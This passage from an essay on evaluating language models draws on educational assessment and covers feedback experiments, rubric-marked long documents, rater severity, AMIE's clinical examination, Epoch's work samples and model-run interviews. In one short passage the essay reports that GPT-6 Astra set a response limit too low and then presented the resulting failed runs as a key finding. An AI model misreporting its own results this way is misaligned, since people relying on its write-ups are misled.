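In all of these experiments with right and wrong answers, the model is told it is wrong only when it is, so a model that changed its answer after any objection would do quite well. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a chemistry model that received the same objection whether its answer was right or wrong. It abandoned 22 to 32 per cent of its right answers and corrected only about 6 per cent of its wrong ones. The model was obeying the feedback rather than learning from it, and the problem was worst after the last stage of its training. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model learns from corrections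 should therefore also object to some of its right answers.

Feedback can also be more useful than automatic marking suggests. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers and asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve them. It fixed 95.6 per cent of the errors with feedback and 86.3 per cent without. On problems that users had raised in real conversations, the figures were 89 and 70 per cent, though human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic marking of these. In the real conversations where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged that version better just 34 per cent of the time. Developers who rely on such a judge could wrongly conclude that feedback does not help.

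### Three ways a test can change a model

Even a correction that works may not last. A test can change what a model does later by three routes.

- **Conversation.** Feedback in a conversation affects the model's next answers, but it is lost when the conversation ends unless something stores it.
- **Developers.** People read the results and change the training, as they did with EvalTree's profiles. Klissarov and colleagues note that developers have to do this by hand because models do not readily adapt during use.
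- **Marked training.** A program marks the model's answers and adjusts the weights accordingly.

When a model is trained on marks, a long answer usually gets a single mark, which doesn't show which step went wrong. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use written feedback to provide more detail. For example, if the model writes a faulty program, their method shows it the error message and computes the probabilities the model then gives to each token. The method then adjusts the weights so that the model gives similar probabilities without seeing the message. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains a model to produce its corrected second answer at the first attempt.

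In this third route, the model learns directly from the test. Nobody has to read the results and decide what to teach, so formative assessment and teaching merge. The drawback is that this contaminates the test, because the model has trained on its questions. The two methods that use written feedback also depend on the first route, because if the model cannot use a correction in conversation, its second answer will be no better than its first, leaving nothing useful to train on.

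### What a test does to a pupil

People need no separate training step, because taking a test changes what they remember. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had one group of students read a short passage in four study periods. Another group read it in one period and then took three tests, writing down what they could remember without getting feedback. Five minutes later, the first group recalled 83 per cent of the passage and the second 71 per cent. But among students who waited a week instead, those who had only read recalled 40 per cent and those who had taken the tests recalled 61 per cent.

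This is the testing effect. A review by Roediger and Karpicke (2006) distinguishes it from the indirect benefits of tests, such as showing pupils what they need to study again. A language model gets neither benefit from an ordinary test run, which leaves its weights unchanged.

The students who only reread the passage were the most confident that they would remember it, so people don't automatically judge their own learning well. They can get better at it, as Sadler wanted pupils to do, and models may be able to learn something similar. In Cupiał and colleagues' experiment, the student models' own feedback helped little more than trying again. But when Klissarov and colleagues trained a model to predict the teacher's comments as well as the student's answers, it became better at correcting itself without a teacher.

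### Systems that keep notes

The main objection to calling a model a poor learner is that a program can store lessons from each conversation for the model to look up later, while the weights stay fixed. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), who work for a company that makes memory software, tested such a system on 97 simulated customer service tasks at a bank. The model attempted every task four times and wrote a rule for next time after each attempt.

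When Mistral Large was told only whether it had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same model without a memory. When it was also given the correct sequence of actions after each failure, its rate was 2.6 times that of the model without a memory. With such corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 39.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 24.8 per cent without a memory. Those averages include the first attempts, when the memory was still empty. Each model also improved with the other's notes. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 points with Claude's notes, and Claude's rose by 7 with Mistral's.

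This is formative assessment in the sense of feedback that helps the pupil improve, if the model and its memory together count as the pupil. But this was an easy version of the test, because it repeated the same tasks and the corrections contained their solutions. Even so, Mistral Large solved only 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without a memory. A fairer test of learning would use new tasks that require the same rules.

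It is also hard to know when a rule applies to a new task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) studies programs that repair code and store what they learn as written skills. A rule learned from one kind of bug can end up in the instructions for another, so the system has to decide which tasks should use which skill. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) also proposes that learning should happen in memory, but concludes that agents cannot yet improve reliably from experience over long periods of use.

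## Written work: long documents marked against an expert checklist

Lawyers, doctors and analysts do much of their work by writing long documents, but few benchmarks include such tasks, because marking is slow and markers disagree. LLMMaps left out written work because an essay mark mixes knowledge of the subject with writing skill. In *ExpertLongBench*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both problems. They had language models write documents such as case summaries and clinical notes, then marked each against a rubric, one item at a time.

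### The documents and the rubrics

ExpertLongBench has 1,050 samples from 11 tasks in nine fields. In law, models summarize civil rights lawsuits and write statements of facts for child welfare cases. A statement of facts often takes a lawyer 20 to 40 hours or more, because the details are spread over hundreds of pages of hearing transcripts. Other tasks include turning a doctor-patient conversation into a clinical note, describing a molecule or a protein, and summarizing a company's environmental and social record. Each sample has a reference answer, which in most tasks is a document a specialist wrote.

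Specialists also helped to write most of the rubrics.

| Task | Items in the rubric | Who worked on it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal case summary | 26 | Legal researchers, in about 11 hours |
| Statement of facts | 41 | Three specialists, in about 8 hours |
| Molecule description | 6 | A chemist |
| Protein description | 5 | Two graduate students in biology |
| Medical diagnosis | Varies by patient | The benchmark's developers, without a specialist |

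To see whether a model could do this work instead, Ruan and colleagues had GPT-4o write a rubric for legal summaries. They judged six of the rubric's 20 items subjective, five unsuitable or redundant, and three too coarse. One item was whether a legal expert had reviewed the summary, which nobody could tell from reading it. Newer models may write better rubrics, but someone who knows the field would still have to check them.

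### How CLEAR marks a document

The marking method, called CLEAR, has three steps.

1. GPT-4o goes through the reference and extracts the information on each rubric item, or records that there is none.
2. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, does the same with the document under test.
3. GPT-4o compares the two extracts for each item, in both directions. An item passes for *recall* if the tested document has everything in the reference, and for *precision* if the reference has everything in the tested document.

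The final score, F1, combines the percentages of items that pass each comparison, and is low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

One lawsuit in the benchmark is a class action by seven people in immigration detention during the Covid-19 pandemic. Two of the 26 checklist items are the cause of action (the legal basis for suing) and the remedy sought. In the reference, the cause of action is a habeas petition, which challenges a detention as unlawful, and a request for a declaratory judgment. The remedies are a declaratory judgment, an injunction, the detainees' release, a ban on using solitary confinement for social distancing, and legal fees.

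Suppose a model's summary gives the cause of action in full but mentions only release and an injunction as remedies. The cause of action passes both comparisons. The remedy passes for precision, because both remedies are in the reference, but fails for recall, because the summary leaves out three others. On these two items, precision is 100 per cent, recall is 50 per cent, and F1 is 67 per cent. If the summary had also said that the detainees wanted damages, the remedy would fail both comparisons and F1 would fall to 50 per cent.

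CLEAR gives no partial credit within a comparison, whereas a teacher might give two marks out of five for the remedies. In one example in the instructions to GPT-4o, a summary lists 15 of the 17 dates on which a court issued orders, and the correct verdict is a fail. The lack of partial credit makes scores lower than most human markers would give the same documents.

The references contain mistakes too. The reference for the detention case places the declaratory action under title 42 of the US Code, but the Declaratory Judgment Act is in title 28, so a summary with the correct citation could lose the mark. Two lawyers' summaries would also differ in places, so a score of 100 is probably not realistic.

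### What the models scored

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average of the 15 models that Ruan and colleagues tested. The table gives F1 scores from *ExpertLongBench* for four of the models, on four tasks and overall.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case summaries | 25.4 | 27.2 | 13.2 | 11.5 |
| Statements of facts | 10.0 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 0.9 |
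| Educational feedback | 47.9 | 56.5 | 29.9 | 35.0 |
| Clinical notes | 44.0 | 54.7 | 25.3 | 26.1 |
| Average of all 11 tasks | 33.4 | 31.0 | 26.5 | 23.2 |

GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on all four of these tasks but worse on average across all eleven, so Gemini must have done better on average on the other seven. As in the BenchHub experiments, which model comes first depends on the mix of tasks.

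The models scored low partly because the prompts left out the marking criteria. The prompt for a statement of facts asks for a chronological and unbiased narrative with page citations, but doesn't mention the 41 items. When the researchers added the rubric to the prompt, GPT-4o's score on this task rose from 6.2 to 32.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 7.9 to 28.6.

Sadler's first condition for improvement was that a learner has a concept of the standard to aim for. Adding the checklist to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score fivefold, though it still missed about two thirds of the marks. Which prompt is fairer depends on what the test is meant to measure. An experienced child welfare lawyer knows what belongs in a statement of facts, so a model that needs the checklist lacks some professional knowledge. But a law firm that uses a model can paste its own checklist into the prompt, so the higher score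 is more relevant to that firm.

Written work also tests kinds of thinking that multiple-choice tests rarely do. GPT-4o sorted the rubric items into four levels adapted from Bloom's taxonomy. The top level was creating, for which Huber and Niklaus had found no benchmark tasks. Most models scored lower on remembering than on understanding, perhaps because specialist facts are rare in training data, and nearly all scored lowest on creating. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first of 11 models on remembering and last on creating.

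All these models are more than a year old. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* sets a comparable task, piecing together long and fragmented medical records for insurance and healthcare cases. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, at 43.9 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra reached 41.7 per cent. Current models therefore still fail most of these cases, but the pass rates can't be compared with F1 scores from ExpertLongBench, because so much depends on how strictly each test is marked. For example, GPT-5 scored 31.0 on ExpertLongBench but 65.9 per cent on the professional rubrics in *ProfBench* (Wang, 2026).

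### HealthBench: criteria for each conversation

ExpertLongBench generally uses one rubric for every document of the same kind. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has separate criteria for each conversation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 medical conversations. The article reports 48,000 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. A GPT model does the marking.

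Separate criteria for each case can capture what matters for one patient, such as telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. A shared rubric makes it easier to find a consistent weakness, such as a model leaving out the remedy in most of its case summaries. Knowing about such a weakness helps a developer, and CRAFT's success with separate rubric criteria suggests that training can use this detail too.

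Averages hide danger here too, because a patient gets one answer and it may be one of the bad ones. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower than average, and that models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

A newer version, HealthBench Professional, covers work that clinicians do. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports a score of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in a workspace for clinicians, 48.1 without the workspace, and 43.7 for doctors with unlimited time and internet access. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 60.5, according to LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*.

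About a third of the examples came from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, which should have put the models at a disadvantage. But OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists completeness among the qualities its health tests assess. This favors models, which can write down every consideration in seconds, while a doctor may mention only the two that matter. The benchmark adjusts scores for length, which reduces this advantage but may not remove it. The result is good evidence that models can write answers that satisfy doctors' criteria, but weaker evidence that they make better clinical decisions.

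### Harsh and lenient markers

Some examiners give higher marks than others for the same work, and examination boards have long had to deal with this. One remedy is double marking, in which two examiners mark a script independently and a third settles any large difference. Another is moderation, in which a senior examiner re-marks a sample of each examiner's scripts. If an examiner's marks in the sample are consistently too low, the board raises all of that examiner's marks.

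A statistical remedy is to estimate each marker's severity along with the pupils' abilities. The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, relates a pupil's chance of passing a task to the pupil's ability and the task's difficulty. The many-facet version adds a term for the marker:

log-odds of passing = ability − difficulty − severity

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. To turn log-odds of L back into a probability, compute 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᴸ). For a pupil with an ability of 1 and a task with a difficulty of 0:

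| Marker | Severity | Log-odds | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −0.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Average | 0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Severe | +0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |

A weaker pupil, with an ability of 0, would also have a 62 per cent chance with the lenient marker. Without a correction, the two pupils would look equally good. To make the correction, a board needs some scripts that several examiners have marked. If one examiner marks only one school's scripts, the board cannot tell whether low marks come from a harsh examiner or a weak school.

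When a single model marks every document, as GPT-4o does in CLEAR's final step, consistently harsh or lenient marking shifts all the scores but doesn't change the ranking much. Severity matters more when a developer has set a pass mark or compares scores from different markers, or when the marker is harsher on some items or writers than on others.

### Models as markers

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) used many-facet Rasch models to compare nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human raters. The raters scored social media comments for hatefulness on ten questions. A higher rating means a more hateful comment, so a severe rater tends to give lower ratings, just as a severe examiner tends to give lower marks.

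All nine models were less severe than the median person, so they called comments hateful more readily. Their severity also varied by question: they were quick to apply the general label "hate speech" but slow to rate a comment as dehumanizing people or calling for violence or genocide. Every model gave high ratings more readily when a comment targeted Muslims. Reversing the order of the questions significantly changed the severity of the four least capable models and nearly halved the odds of moving up to the next rating for one of them, GPT-OSS 120B. Moderation that adds the same correction to all of a marker's scores would not fix problems like these.

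Models can also agree with one another while using a rating scale badly. On the question about violence, the nine models' ratings were fairly consistent, with an agreement statistic of 0.76, where 1 is perfect. But the steps of the scale were out of order. Moving a rater from "agree" to "strongly agree" did not take a more hateful comment than reaching "agree", as it should.

Rating insults differs from marking a legal summary, but there is similar evidence from schoolwork. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, had a GPT model, DeepSeek and Qianwen each mark 996 short science answers three times. The models' marks correlated at about 0.90, so they put the answers in much the same order. Their average marks were also close, at 2.16, 2.08 and 1.99 out of 4. But a difference in severity that barely shows in the averages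 can still decide whether many pupils pass. With a pass mark of 3, GPT passed 69 per cent of the correct answers and Qianwen only 50 per cent.

The GPT model agreed with the dataset's official verdicts on 84.5 per cent of the answers. This sounds high, but the published figures imply that only about a quarter of the answers were correct, so a marker who failed everyone would have agreed on about 75 per cent. Cohen's kappa allows for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance a marker achieves:

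kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement was about 62 per cent, which gives a moderate kappa of 0.59. Averaging the three models' marks gave 0.55, so triple marking did no better than the best single marker. Zhao and Li had no independent marks from teachers, so the study doesn't show how a teacher's kappa would compare.

The same caution applies to CLEAR. *ExpertLongBench* reports that GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of specialists 91 to 92 per cent of the time on descriptions of molecules and proteins. These are among the easiest tasks to mark. Their rubrics have only five or six items, and other models' marks correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.98 on average, compared with 0.43 on statements of facts. In an earlier round of testing, models failed about nine in ten of the protein items. If the specialists checked a typical sample, a marker who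 failed every item would have matched them about as often as GPT-4o did. The high agreement is reassuring about the marking of molecule descriptions, but it is little evidence that GPT-4o marks the legal tasks well.

Researchers usually defend model judges by showing that their scores correlate with human ratings. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general criticism that those ratings may themselves be poor measures, because researchers often define criteria vaguely and raters interpret them differently. The paper examines how three studies used SummEval, a popular set of human ratings of news summaries. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and gave each a score from 1 to 5 for fluency. The later studies had models judge summaries singly or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. One gave no definition of fluency,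 and another used its own. These differences make it hard to interpret a correlation between the models' scores and the human ratings.

This criticism is strongest for judges who give an overall mark for a quality such as fluency or helpfulness. CLEAR uses a much narrower question, whether one short extract contains the information in another, and a person can check the answer in a few seconds. It still relies on the human references, which have gaps and mistakes. The developers also chose the case summaries partly for how much of the rubric they covered, so the references fit the rubric better than an ordinary lawyer's summary would.

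### Does a checklist separate knowledge from fluency?

Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that model judges confuse criteria. For instance, a text's fluency can affect its marks for relevance. The worry that led LLMMaps to leave out essays therefore applies to the marker as well as the writer, since the writer is fluent and that fluency may influence the marks.

CLEAR deals with much of this by comparing extracts instead of whole documents, so elegant sentences alone earn no marks. In an earlier test of 11 models, the case summaries contained something on 84 to 96 per cent of the rubric items, but the best F1 score was only 16.5. Most of the summaries looked complete but got most of the details wrong or left them unfinished. A marker relying on a general impression would probably have scored them higher.

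A low score still doesn't show that a model lacks legal knowledge. The model receives the facts of each case in documents, so it may have misread them, selected the wrong facts, or failed to identify which details the rubric required. The checklist removes the effect of fluency on the score but doesn't measure these other abilities separately.

CLEAR also ignores anything outside its checklist. A summary could invent a courtroom scene without losing marks if the scene didn't affect any item on the list. CLEAR gives no credit for a clear order of events or for emphasis either, though a statement of facts is meant to help persuade a judge. Schools that care about both content and writing often mark them separately. A benchmark could do the same, but whoever marks the writing would have to judge style without being swayed by content, which model judges have trouble doing.

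## Clinical stations, work samples and interviews: testing performance and presentation

A driving test is a performance assessment in the educational sense, unlike the written questions that Puchert and colleagues counted as performance in LLMMaps. Part of a doctor's job is to find out what symptoms a patient has, and a question that describes them in full doesn't test this. A model that picks the right diagnosis from the description might never have asked the patient about half of those symptoms.

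Three projects have come closer to the educational meaning. Google put a medical chatbot through a version of medical students' practical exam. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its staff's work, and a team led from the Korean university KAIST had one model interview others. The interview also tests something like presentation, which LLMMaps left out.

### AMIE and the clinical examination

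Medical schools test practical skill with the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Students move through timed stations, often 8 to 12. At each one, an actor plays a patient from a script, and the student takes a history, makes a diagnosis or gives advice. An examiner watches and marks the student against a checklist.

Using actors instead of real patients makes the test fairer because every student sees the same cases. Having several stations also matters because a student who handles chest pain well may handle headaches badly.

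Google's researchers built AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) to question patients by text chat and suggest diagnoses. Its underlying model, PaLM 2, is now several generations old. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) describes AMIE's training and reports the first results of its examination. *Nature* published the final version in 2025.

AMIE's training included a formative cycle of simulated consultations, in which AMIE played the patient, the doctor and a critic that was given the correct diagnosis. The critic commented on the doctor's questions and manner, then the doctor began again with the same patient. After two rounds of criticism, the researchers trained AMIE on the improved conversations and repeated the process with the new version. Each repetition produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 medical conditions.

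Tu and colleagues say three things limited the improvement: how well they could describe a good consultation, how useful the critic's comments were, and how well AMIE could act on them. These are close to Sadler's conditions for a pupil to benefit from feedback.

The examination compared AMIE with 20 qualified primary care doctors, ten in Canada and ten in India, who had a median of seven years' experience after training. The cases came from Canada, India and the United Kingdom. Each case went through four steps.

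1. An actor held two text consultations of up to 20 minutes, one with a doctor and one with AMIE, in random order. The researchers didn't tell the actor which was which, and both the doctor and AMIE had instructions not to reveal it.
2. The actor rated each consultation on 26 criteria, such as how well the other party had responded to the patient's concerns.
3. The doctor and AMIE each listed between three and ten possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, and recommended tests, treatment and follow-up.
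4. A specialist in the relevant field, who had the correct diagnosis, read both sets of material in random order and rated them on 32 criteria without knowing which came from AMIE.

The researchers adapted many of the criteria from those used to assess real doctors, including the marksheets of a British practical examination for physicians. A single specialist rated both consultations for each case, so a harsh marker would have lowered both scores, but the ratings don't show how often two specialists would have disagreed.

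### What AMIE was better at

In the *Nature* version, which covers 159 cases, specialists rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 criteria, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. AMIE's diagnoses were also more accurate than the doctors'.

The main measure of accuracy was the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis, or a closely related one, appeared among the first N on the list, for each N from one to ten. In the 2024 version, which had 149 cases, AMIE scored higher than the doctors at every N. The comparison is fairest for the first three places, because everyone had to list at least three diagnoses. The doctors listed only 5.4 on average, so they had fewer chances than AMIE to include the correct one further down.

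Tu and colleagues also tested where AMIE's advantage came from by having it diagnose the patients from transcripts of the doctors' consultations. Its diagnoses were about as accurate as when it had questioned the patients itself, and in both conditions they were more accurate than the doctors'. AMIE was therefore about as good as the doctors at getting information from patients, and better at interpreting it. Another model marked the diagnoses in this comparison, but its marks followed the same trends as the specialists'.

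This result is slightly awkward for performance assessment, because AMIE and the doctors were level at questioning a patient, the skill that a clinical station can test and a written question can't. A written test that gave both the same case notes might have found most of AMIE's advantage in diagnosis at a fraction of the cost. But it would not have shown that AMIE could collect the information unaided, which nobody could have assumed beforehand.

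The ratings for manner are harder to interpret. Doctors usually consult in person, by telephone or by video, and these doctors had only two practice sessions with the chat system, whereas AMIE was trained for this format. AMIE also wrote much longer replies, which Tu and colleagues suggest may have given the impression of more time and care. Patients are known to be more satisfied when doctors spend longer with them. The difference in style also weakened the blinding, because an actor or specialist could often have guessed which one was AMIE.

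In a text consultation, the doctor can't examine the patient, hear breathlessness or notice that someone looks frightened. The actors, who were medical students, trainee doctors and nurse practitioners, may have described their symptoms more clearly than ordinary patients would. The study also left out children's medicine, psychiatry and intensive care. It showed that a 2024 system could outperform doctors at typed consultations with well-briefed actors, a narrower skill than practising medicine.

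### From the examination to the clinic

Later studies removed some of these limits. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), the actors could upload photographs of skin conditions, laboratory results and heart tracings during the chat, and a newer version of AMIE had to interpret them. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* extended each case to three visits, usually about two days apart. New information emerged at each visit, so AMIE and the doctors had to revise their treatment plans. The researchers also added a multiple-choice test on medicines, which pharmacists checked. Testing drug knowledge separately seems sensible, because a written test can cover many more drugs than an actor can ask about.

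Both studies used actors, but in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), real patients chatted with AMIE before urgent appointments at a primary care clinic, and their doctors could read the transcript or a summary. The doctors completed 60 surveys, but in 16 cases they had not had a chance to look at AMIE's material. In the other 44 surveys, doctors rated the material helpful in 75 per cent and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in the appointment in 57 per cent.

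These surveys are evidence about whether the system is useful in a working clinic, which the examination could not measure. The 16 surveys from appointments where the doctor had no chance to look at AMIE's material also count, since a tool can't help a doctor who hasn't seen its output. But a doctor's opinion that the chat helped is weaker evidence than a comparison of patients' health with and without it. A change in the doctor's behaviour could also be for the worse, although doctors called the chat harmful in at most one of the 44 surveys.

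### Epoch AI's work samples

Employers sometimes give job applicants a piece of the job to do, which psychologists call a work-sample test. Epoch AI, which studies progress in AI, has done the same with language models. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed taking tasks that people do regularly, judging how well AI does them, and checking again as it improves. Anson Ho, who wrote it, tried this with tasks from his own work, and the AI failed all of them.

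Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report a larger trial from October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the details. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas:

- designing graphics
- writing short research reports
- building interactive data tools
- researching AI data centres
- designing research projects

Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

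Epoch's staff marked the results against the standard they expect of a human colleague. A score of 100 per cent means that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average of 65 per cent. Hong and colleagues call this a failure because every piece of work would have gone back for correction if an employee had submitted it, although the same score would be a comfortable pass in most school examinations.

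The standard is demanding because a piece of work must meet every criterion at once. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria and a model has a 95 per cent chance of meeting each. If the chances are independent, it will meet all 20 only 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, of the time. At 82 per cent per criterion, the figure is 2 per cent. Real criteria are not independent, since one misunderstanding can cause a model to fail several, but the calculation shows why a model with a high average score may still produce very little work that meets them all. The criteria the models failed were also the harder ones. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

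*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The two leading models performed very differently from each other, although they roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

| Round | Model | Epoch's work tasks | Capabilities Index |
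|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65% | 166 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 65% | 169 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 82% | Roughly tied |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% | Roughly tied |

In October, GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead on the index but level on Epoch's tasks. In November, the two companies' models were about level on the index, but Fable was 17 points ahead on the tasks. The index was therefore a poor guide to which of two strong models would do better on Epoch's tasks, though it may still separate strong models from weak ones.

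This is partly because the index is itself an average. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down an earlier edition of the index, in which GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. Astra's mathematics score of 170 was a record, but it trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering by 164 to 167. An employer with few mathematical problems to solve would have preferred Fable 5.1 despite its lower overall score.

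Results from work samples also depend on which work is chosen. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. They chose fields where they expect the most capable models to matter most, and deliberately left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite poor results in software engineering. This ranking and Epoch's could both be right, because they are based on different jobs.

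### Faults that an answer key would miss

The models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. By November, two Claude models could analyse a data centre as well as Epoch expects a contractor to. On open-ended research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main finding.

In an example from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models but set the limit on response length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A person who read only the write-up might have believed it. Someone had to look at how the experiment worked to see that the limit had caused the failures.

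In another task, Epoch provided many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. Fable 5.1 crammed so much information into its chart that the point was hard to find, while Epoch's designer made a simple chart. In the November round, models also chose their own output over better work by people. This matters for formative use because Sadler's learner has to know what good work looks like before trying to produce it, and a model that chooses its own cluttered chart over the designer's is unlikely to revise it.

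One task dropped out of the test because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch has partly automated that step. This is good for Epoch, but if testers remove each task once models master it, the average score will stay low even as models take over more of the work. To follow progress, readers need to know which tasks were removed as well as the score on those that remain.

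### When one model interviews another

Teachers also learn what pupils know by talking to them. An oral examiner can rephrase a question, point out a mistake and ask for the reasoning behind an answer. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, gave this role to GPT-4o.

1. The interviewer takes a question from an existing benchmark and changes it, so that a model can't simply repeat an answer from its training data.
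2. The interviewed model answers. If it makes a mistake, the interviewer comments on it without giving the correct answer, and the model tries again.
3. The interviewer then asks follow-up questions that depend on what the model has said.
4. At the end, a report gives scores at each stage, examples of typical errors, and a summary in words of the model's strengths and weaknesses.

The follow-ups differ by task. On factual questions, the interviewer asks for information missing from the answer. On reasoning problems, it asks how the model reached a particular step or changes one of the conditions. After a puzzle about David's sisters and brothers, for example, it asked how many brothers David would have if each sister had two. On writing tasks, it might ask for the same content in a different format.

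Kim and colleagues interviewed six models on 500 problems from MATH. The table gives the percentage each model got right on an ordinary test, with the original questions and no feedback, and at each attempt in the interview.

| Model | Ordinary test | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.3 | 44.4 | 56.6 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 45.4 | 30.3 | 42.9 | 48.3 |
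| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.8 | 25.4 | 43.6 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.2 | 12.8 | 21.7 | 30.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.2 | 8.2 | 23.6 | 34.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 14.0 | 8.8 | 22.2 | 34.8 |

Every model did worse on the changed questions than on the originals. Contamination is one possible explanation, but there are at least two others. The changed questions may have been harder, although Kim and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty similar. The interviewer also marked the working, not just the answer, and on 3 per cent of the problems GPT-3.5 reached the correct answer but made a mistake along the way.

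The most useful result is that feedback changed the ranking, which a fixed set of questions could not have shown. Qwen2.5-Math, a small model specialized in mathematics, beat the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B by more than five points on the ordinary test. After two rounds of feedback, Llama was ahead by seven. Someone who wants a single answer would choose Qwen, while someone who expects to discuss the problem with the model might do better with Llama.

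Kim and colleagues also say that feedback narrowed the gaps between models, because the weak ones improved so much. On MATH the effect was slight: the gap between the best and worst model fell only from 36 points to 34. Some of the improvement probably comes from having another try, as in the feedback experiments described earlier. The interview had no comparison group that tried again without feedback.

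On DepthQA, a set of questions about science and technology, the models' first answers were so accurate that feedback could improve them only slightly. GPT-4o scored 98.7 per cent on its first attempt and 99.9 on its third. The written report still included the criticism that GPT-4o struggled to be concise and often gave too much detail. Like EvalTree's weakness profiles, such a comment gives a developer more information than the score does.

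An interviewer can also base follow-up questions on what the model actually said, which avoids a problem with fixed conversations. MT-Bench, an older test, has 80 pairs of questions. Some of the second questions refer to the first answer, for instance by asking the model to explain its third example, which makes no sense if the model gave only two.

But the interviewer also makes mistakes. Kim and colleagues put GPT-4o's accuracy in the role at about 90 per cent. A human examiner who misunderstands an answer will sometimes realize it when the candidate objects, but a model under test may abandon a correct answer instead of objecting. GPT-4o also came first in the interviews it conducted. It came first on the ordinary test too, so its lead wasn't necessarily due to bias towards itself, but a different interviewer would have made the result more convincing.

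### Comparing the three kinds of test

| | AMIE's examination | Epoch's work samples | LLM-as-an-Interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Typed consultation with an actor | Real office tasks with the usual tools | Benchmark questions with discussion |
| Number of tasks | 159 cases | 11 in October 2026 | 500 on MATH, 500 on DepthQA and about 400 others |
| Marking | Specialists and actors | Epoch's staff | GPT-4o |
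| Main cost | Doctors' and actors' time | Staff time for marking | Computing |

Epoch's test is the most realistic of the three because its tasks are real work. AMIE's examination imitates a consultation and leaves out whatever an actor can't convey by typing. The interview is realistic because many people use a chatbot that way, asking a question, objecting to the answer and asking again, whereas few ask it competition mathematics questions.

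Realistic tests take a lot of time and work. AMIE's 159 cases needed two consultations each, which could take up to 106 hours of the actors' time and 53 hours of the doctors', not counting the time spent filling in questionnaires and reading transcripts. Epoch needed no actors, but Hong and colleagues say its test takes more work than most benchmarks. The interview runs in minutes and needs no human marker, so developers could use it on every new checkpoint, whereas assembling 20 doctors each time would be impractical.

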